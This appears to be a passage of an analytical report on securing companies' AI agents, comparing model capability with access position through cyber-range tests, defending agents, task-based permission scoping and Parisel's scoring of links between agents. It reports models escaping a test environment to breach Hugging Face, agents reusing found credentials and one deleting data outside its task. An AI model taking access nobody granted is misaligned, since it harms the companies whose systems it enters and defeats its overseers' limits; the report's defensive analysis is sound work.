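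This is strong evidence that capability can matter more than any record of an agent's position would suggest. The three models had the same access, so a reviewer working from the designers' plans would have estimated the same small reach for all three. That estimate would have been about right for GPT-5.6 Sol but far too low for the other two, because they could find routes that the designers had missed.

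A setup mistake also improved the models' position. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, so this can't explain why the Astra models did better, but it might have been necessary for their success. AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold separately. If it runs the same model from both starting points, the results will show how much a better position helps an agent that is already very capable.

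Other features of the test made it easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had automated defences but no security team to notice the intruder and respond, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. The test was harder in that the network had no real users or forgotten old systems, which often give an attacker a way in.

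The contrast between no successes and eleven out of eleven probably exaggerates the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy counts only complete success, and AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have managed it with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on other security tests. On a set of attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges with real software and hardware, it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. These are big improvements, but they make GPT-6 Astra only about twice as likely to succeed.

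### The same model with more information

An intruder that knows the network has an advantage over one that doesn't, even if both use the same model. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 computers in total. An agent could receive one of three levels of information. The lowest gave only the address of the computer where it should start, the middle added the layout of the network, and the highest added specific weaknesses and hints.

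GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, did best. It solved 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks, and 46.3% when it had more concrete hints.

An agent's access to such information depends partly on its position in the company. Many companies keep network diagrams and security scan results in shared folders, and an agent with permission to read those folders has information similar to the researchers' hints. A reviewer who asks only what the agent can change would miss this access, as in Teixeira's case. The hints were probably better than most companies' documents, though, because the researchers knew exactly where the weaknesses were.

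### Defending agents

AISI's simulations do not show what happens when someone tries to stop the intruder. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, added a second AI agent to the network to strengthen it, watch for intrusions and respond to them during the attack. They report that the attacking agent's success ranged from 41% to 100% without a defender and from 0% to 55% with one.

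These two ranges don't cover the same networks. The 41% is the share of targets that the attacker reached across eight scenarios, including large ones that it couldn't finish. The researchers report a defender's effect mostly for networks that the attacker had completely taken over on its own. Comparing each network with and without a defender is more informative.

| Network | Attacker alone | With a defending agent |
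|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | 100% of targets | 0% |
| 30 computers | 100% of targets | 0% |
| Military intelligence, 16 computers | 16 computers taken over | 0 |
| Large company, 13 computers | 11 computers taken over | About 6 |

The first two rows show the defence that worked best. The last figure follows from the researchers' statement that the number of computers taken over fell by 45%, and the 55% probably comes from the same statement. In that network, the defender also slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

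Delay may also account for some of the zeros. Sessions on the first two networks lasted 60 minutes, so a defender that delayed the attacker for just over an hour would score the same as one that kept it out permanently. AISI's successful runs on Zero Energy typically took most of a day or longer. Delay still helps a company if a person is ready to step in.

The attacker's results alone support both sides of the argument. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the choice of model had the most effect on how far the attacker got. A smaller model in the same starting position reached none of the targets on the first group of networks. On another network, where the main attacking agent had captured about half of the 27 targets, the smaller model captured one. But every successful move from one computer to another relied on credentials. A strong model got further because it was better at finding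 and using them, and it could not have made those moves if the credentials had been missing. Most companies should probably remove credentials, as someone who favours controlling position would conclude, but a strong enough model will probably find the ones they forget, which is a reason to control capability too.

The smaller model was almost useless as an attacker but much better as a defender. On the first group of networks, it protected as many targets as Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model, and finished its first round of strengthening in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus. It could compete with Opus in this role because a defender starts with control of the computers it protects, while an attacker has to discover the network and gain control of it one computer at a time.

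The advantage had limits. On the large company's network, the smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus did, but it failed to replace the network's credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 computers, as many as with no defender. A good position was enough for routine tasks, but not when the defender had to decide what to do next. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company behind the smaller model, so its bad result is somewhat more convincing than its good ones.

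Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also varied the defender's position. In one arrangement, a single defender sat on a computer on a critical path through the network. In another, every computer had its own defender. In the third, one defender had full control of all the computers from a central machine. The third arrangement is convenient, but it gives one agent greater reach than any other in the company. A mistake by that agent, or an outsider who tricked it, could do more damage than most intruders.

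This may be one reason why companies are slow to use such defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A company that gives a defending agent control of its live systems risks damage to them, while an attacker doesn't care if its agent breaks something in the victim's network. The defender in the experiment could act freely, so the results show what a defender can do when a company trusts it with that much control, which many companies won't do.

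### Access that nobody granted

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach is clear evidence that capable agents can gain access nobody granted them.

Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Martin writes that in most of the summer's cases the models got in by basic means, including the reuse of exposed credentials, as the PocketOS agent had done with a token it found in a file. Better control of credentials would have prevented at least some of these incidents, whichever model was running. However, developers tell the models in such tests to attack something, often with reduced safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often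 an agent doing ordinary office work would try to get past its limits.

### Safeguards tied to capability

AI developers conclude from results like these that protection should depend on what a model can do. Most of the developer safety policies that METR reviewed set capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

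OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" and GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, as "High". Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. When OpenAI tested requests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses less, but only to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. So a policy based on capability also involves deciding who gets access to what.

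The best argument for putting capability first is that it can change the risk when nothing about the company changes. A network like Zero Energy would have withstood GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, at least on AISI's budget, but would have fallen to a model from the same developer a few months later with the same permissions. Companies that review access once a year will be slow to notice such a change. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of security task leading models could reliably complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

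A threshold is less useful for deciding which of a company's agents needs attention. If a company runs 50 agents on one model, all 50 have the same rating, even if one holds the password to the production database and the others only draft emails. Testers also choose the position from which they measure capability, usually that of an attacker with tools, a network connection and a clear goal. This is a sensible way for a developer to look for the worst a model could do, but few agents in a company have a job like that.

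Agents can also do serious damage far below these thresholds. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, never completed The Last Ones, an attack on a weakly defended network.

Developers' safeguards also protect companies only from models the developers control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. One open-weight model, GLM-5.2, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 had, at an estimated $46 per run. Open-weight models may not match the more recent jumps as quickly. If they do, the safeguards on a leading model give a company a few months to fix its own network.

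### Computing power and business users in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines capability with something closer to position. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to meet extra duties, including testing the model, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that qualify it for this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using seven criteria in Annex XIII.

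The first four criteria describe the model and its training: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the training data, the computing power used for training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The fifth covers tests of the model's capabilities, including how autonomous it is and "the tools it has access to". The sixth is the model's reach in the EU market, and the Act presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The seventh is the number of registered end users.

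The Annex thus treats tool access as part of capability. This makes some sense for a regulator, who has to judge a model together with whatever its developer supplies with it. But the developer often doesn't know which tools a customer will connect later. When an owner gives an agent a new password, the agent's model and its standing under the Annex stay the same.

The number of business users measures a model's position in the economy as a whole. Regulators have good reason to count users, since one flaw can affect them all at once, but the count doesn't show what each company lets the model do. Suppose 12,000 firms use one model to draft emails, and 40 electricity companies use another to run their control systems. Only the first model would meet the Annex's presumption of high impact, although a mistake by the second could cause a blackout.

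## Two proposals for limiting an agent by its position

Developers' capability thresholds and the EU's criteria rate a model before any company has decided where to put it. Two proposals from 2026 would instead limit an agent's position, whatever model it runs on. One would give an agent only the permissions its current task needs. The other would score each agent by which other agents it can influence, so a company can break up dangerous combinations.

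### From least privilege to job roles

The argument for least privilege goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". However clever the program or user is, this limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege. In one of their examples, an airline's reservation clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers the clerk can name, but can't print the full passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to a manager.

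They used "job" to mean the piece of work at hand, but companies came to apply the principle to jobs in the everyday sense. In 1995, NIST's *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control* described a system that grants permissions to roles such as doctor, nurse or bank teller, and assigns people to those roles. It noted that fitting access exactly to each person's work is often difficult or costly, so people in a job category may get more access than they need.

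In *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, O'Connor and Loomis (2010) estimated that under 4% of employees at larger American organisations had their permissions managed through roles in 1995, and 41% in 2009. Roles cost about $241 per employee to set up and saved about $143 a year compared with older methods, such as keeping a separate list of users for each system. They add that strict least privilege may cost too much, in which case a company has to choose between giving some people too many permissions or too few.

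Granting too many permissions or too few can be expensive. In 2008 a trader at the French bank Société Générale used a combination of permissions to create fictitious trades, much as Leeson had done, and the bank lost €4.9 billion. Each missing permission costs less, but missing permissions affect far more people. For a hypothetical financial firm with 10,000 employees, O'Connor and Loomis estimated that roles saved $24,000 a year in administrators' time and $298,000 in time that employees would otherwise have spent waiting for access.

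### Computing permissions from the task

An agent with a job role holds every credential the role might need, even during a task that uses none of them. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposed working out an agent's permissions separately for each task. This was impractical for human employees because somebody had to handle every request. But an agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can read it and set the permissions immediately.

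Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* takes a similar approach and treats each run on a task as a separate agent, so tomorrow's run of the same job starts afresh. It acknowledges that a single task may need broad access. For example, an agent that sorts through the night's alerts might have to look at logs, databases and source code.

Noyan tested the proposal in September 2026 in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

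1. The agent's department must be allowed to hold the permission at all.
2. A language model reads the task and gives each permission a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the task is to need it. The riskiest permissions need a score of 0.8, and the least risky need 0.4.
3. Fixed rules remove dangerous combinations. For example, an agent that can read the database usually can't also send requests to websites, because it could use them to leak the data.

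The test used 600 tasks from six departments of an invented company. A language model wrote the tasks and labelled each with the fewest permissions it needed, out of 15. Noyan used 500 tasks to train RoBERTa-large, a small language model, and kept 100 for testing. Each permission counted for 3, 2 or 1 points depending on its risk, and all 15 together came to 31 points.

| What decides the permissions | Share of the 31 points removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
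|---|---|---|
| Department only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task text only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department and task text | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus the rules on combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

With limits by department, an agent kept 22.35 points on average. When the system also read the task text, this fell to 4.85, of which only about 0.5 came from permissions that the task didn't need. This is a large improvement, but the percentages in the middle column also count needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

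The main problem is that 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. With 100 test tasks, the true rate could be from about 16% to 32%. Noyan had decided in advance that a system would be fit for use if it left fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and at least 90% of its grants were correct, averaged across the permissions. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that Noyan tested as an alternative to RoBERTa, left 14% of tasks without a needed permission at the same thresholds, but granted more permissions that tasks didn't need. Both models are weak by current standards, so a newer one would probably do better.

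Noyan attributes most of the remaining errors to overly broad permissions. For example, a single permission covers reading the database, whether the agent needs product names or salaries, and it accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants. Broad permissions explain the unneeded grants better than the missing ones, which were spread almost evenly over 12 permissions.

If a company ran 1,000 such tasks a week, about 230 would fail or need a person to add a permission. Some of the security could be lost when people review these requests, since those who receive many tend to approve nearly all of them, as Claude Code's users did.

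The rules on combinations made no difference because the language model never granted a banned pair. When Noyan removed the model to imitate an attacker getting past it, the rules cut three departments' points by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both halves of the banned pair. Noyan suggests applying the rules while the agent works, so that they block the agent only when it tries to use the second half of a pair, but hasn't tested this.

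### Whether a withheld credential is really absent

Noyan's central claim is that an agent can't misuse a credential nobody issued. This is true of that credential, and it is the best argument for limiting position, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what the next model will be able to do.

However, the claim depends on how the company withholds the credential. If the company creates a new credential for each task and cancels it afterwards, an agent with a different task will not find one to use. If the company keeps one permanent password and shows it only to agents that need it, a copy may end up in a log or a support case, where other agents could find it. Short-lived credentials would also have helped with Drift, whose token for Zscaler still worked weeks after Zscaler had stopped using Drift.

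A service still has to issue the short-lived credentials. Noyan assumes that the company can trust this service, the language model that reads the task and the program that hands out tasks. An intruder who controlled the service could create any credential it was able to issue, which would make the service as attractive a target as Drift was.

An agent can also use its legitimate permissions to obtain credentials that nobody gave it. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links. A reset link may let the agent set a new password for an account outside its task. At PocketOS, the agent's task was in the staging environment, and it found the token in a file. Noyan's system would probably have let it read files, since coding requires that.

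The effect of removing credentials still depends partly on the agent's capability. Suppose a company reduces an agent's powerful credentials from 10 to 2, but another 10 remain in old files. A weak agent that finds one of these will have 3 credentials instead of 11, a reduction of 73%. A strong agent that finds eight will have 10 instead of 18, a reduction of 44%. The company has taken 8 credentials away from each agent, as Noyan's claim implies, but the strong one still has more than three times as many as the weak one.

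Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protections that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system. They also recommended checking every access to every object. Railway checked the PocketOS agent's token and found it valid, but the check did not show that Crane had created the token for a different purpose.

The task text is another weakness. Noyan acknowledges that the language model will grant too many permissions if an attacker has tampered with the task description, and all 600 tasks in the dataset were legitimate. In a company with many agents, one agent often writes another's tasks. If a deployment agent's permissions depend on the ticket it is working on, the triage agent that writes the ticket influences those permissions. If the ticket were to delete old backups, the system would grant permission to delete backups, and this would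 be correct by its own standard.

### Measuring the distance between resources

Parisel's theory of least autonomy, published in July 2026, deals with this kind of influence between agents. It starts from a tree of everything the company's agents can use. The whole company is at the top (depth 0), followed by departments (depth 1) and teams (depth 2), with individual resources such as files and databases below them.

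The distance between two different resources is 2^-(2D+1), where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both. For a payroll file in Finance and a code repository in Engineering, that branch is the whole company, so D is 0 and the distance is 1/2. For two files whose lowest shared branch is the Finance department, D is 1 and the distance is 1/8. Each additional level that two resources share divides the distance by four.

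Parisel then multiplies the distance by a number from 1 to 2, depending on the more sensitive of the two resources. Sensitivity covers confidentiality (whether a leak would do harm) and integrity (whether a false entry would do harm).

| Lowest branch the resources share | D | Distance | Score after the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| One department | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
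| One team | 2 | 0.031 | 0.031 to 0.063 |

The score is meant to show how widely the access of one agent, or of several combined, spans the company. Because the multiplier can at most double a distance, two resources in different departments always score higher than two in the same department. The canteen menu and the office seating plan score 0.5 if different departments keep them, whereas the supplier list and the payments ledger, which together might let an agent pay a fake supplier, score at most 0.25 if Finance keeps both.

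This is a weakness, because people often commit fraud within one department. Leeson did his trading and settlement work in the same office, so the distance between them would have been small. Parisel has a separate check for agents that can approve their own access, which might have caught him.

### Drawing links between three agents

Parisel draws a link from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The first agent must be able to write something that the second can read, or the two must be able to message each other. Their score must also meet a threshold that the company chooses. For agents that share a resource, this is the largest score between anything the first can write and anything the second can read.

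Suppose a company has three agents. An invoice agent writes notes about suppliers. A payment agent reads those notes and can read and update the payments ledger. A budget agent reads the ledger and can read and change the settings of the company's cloud servers, so it can shut some down when spending is too high. The notes and the ledger belong to Finance, and the server settings belong to Engineering. The ledger has a multiplier of 1.5, and the other resources have a multiplier of 1.

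| Possible link | What the agents share | Largest score | Linked at a threshold of 0.5? | Linked at 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice to payment | Supplier notes | 0.125 × 1.5 = 0.1875 | No | Yes |
| Payment to budget | Payments ledger | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice to budget | Nothing | None | No | No |

With the threshold at 0.5, the invoice agent has no links, and Parisel's method counts only its own permission to write notes. With the threshold at 0.15, the invoice agent can reach the payment agent and, through that agent, the budget agent, so the method counts everything all three can do as the invoice agent's exposure. This chain is plausible because a false note could cause an overpayment, and the budget agent could respond to the extra spending by shutting down a server.

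A company passes Parisel's test if it has approved every link, no agent's exposure extends beyond a set limit, and no linked agents form a forbidden combination. A combination is forbidden, for example, if an agent can influence the agent that approves its requests. Parisel calls these combinations collusion, although the agents need not intend anything.

### How much depends on the threshold

Parisel's example has ten agents and a threshold of 0.21875. This is the score between highly sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering, which both belong to an Operations division. The method finds four links and two cases of collusion. In one case, an agent that requests a release can influence the agent that decides whether to allow it.

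Three of the four links score exactly 0.21875. At a threshold of 0.22 they would disappear, and so would both cases of collusion, which depend on those links. Parisel acknowledges that the threshold is a policy choice, and he recommends setting it at a boundary that matters to the company and recording the reason. But a company that finds too many problems could remove most of them from its results by raising the threshold slightly.

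The score also depends on the shape of the tree. If the example company abolished the Operations division and put Finance and Engineering directly under the top level, a score of 0.21875 between them would rise to 0.875. This reorganisation on paper would quadruple the score without changing any agent's permissions.

### What the score leaves out

An agent that can only read the customer database gets the same score as one that can delete it, because two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. Parisel lists this as a limitation and leaves a scale of severity to future work.

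Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for banks' AI agents that partly reflects the severity of what their tools can do. A tool that only reads internal data counts for 0.5 points, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, counts for 5. They add up the points for an agent's tools, cap the total at 20, and combine it with ratings of the agent's possible impact and its freedom from supervision.

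The cap stops a harmless agent with dozens of tools from ranking among the most dangerous, but it makes 40 tools for wire transfers count the same as 40 for reading data. The low weight for reading would also have understated the risk from Drift, because thieves did their damage by using its tokens to read customer records. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their method only in a simulation with 17 agents.

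Parisel's score has another gap where agents share a resource, because it counts what the second agent can read but not what it can change. If the budget agent could change the server settings but not read them, the payment agent's link to it would score 0 instead of 0.75, even though the budget agent could still shut the servers down. Most agents can read what they can change, so this may not happen often. Parisel's limit on each agent's own exposure might also flag the budget agent anyway.

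A more basic problem is that a central agent and a peripheral one can have the same exposure. Suppose a hub agent exchanges messages with five leaves, and each of these pairs scores above the threshold. Parisel treats messages as influence in both directions, so each leaf can reach the hub and, through it, the other four leaves. All six agents therefore have the same exposure, which is everything that any of them can do. Yet in Abedini and colleagues' experiment, an attacker did far better from the hub than from a leaf. The score is a reasonable outer limit on what could happen, but it can't help a company decide which of the six agents to worry about first.

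Neither Parisel's score nor Narayanan and Nagaraj's has a term for capability, so an agent's score would stay the same if its owner replaced a model from 2024 with the best one available today. The advantage is that a company can change models overnight without redrawing its map. Narayanan and Nagaraj do require the company to suspend and retest an agent whenever its model changes, which is a sensible way to allow for capability without putting a number on it.

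However, both scores cover only the access that a company knows about, so they would have missed the routes that two OpenAI models found through Zero Energy. Parisel's map covers only agents, so it would not have included the Meta employee who acted on an agent's bad advice unless the company had added its staff.

### A screening tool without a test

Parisel would accept much of this criticism. He describes the method as a way to find configurations that deserve review, and writes that a positive result doesn't show that any agent has bad intentions or that the chain of events has ever happened. A security team with hundreds of agents needs a way to choose which combinations to examine, and a list of individual permissions won't show that the invoice agent could affect the servers.

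A screening tool can still be poor if it flags too much or misses what matters. Parisel leaves the accuracy of the screening to future work, and his only example is an invented company. There seems to be no published test of his score or Noyan's system on real incidents.

Such a test would need records of how companies had set up their agents before anything went wrong, including companies where nothing did. Suppose the score flagged 200 of 1,000 pairs of agents, and 8 of the next year's 10 incidents involved a flagged pair. The incident rate would be 4% for flagged pairs and 0.25% for the rest, so the score would be well worth using. If only 2 of the 10 incidents involved a flagged pair, the rate would be 1% in both groups, and the score would be no better than picking 200 pairs at random.
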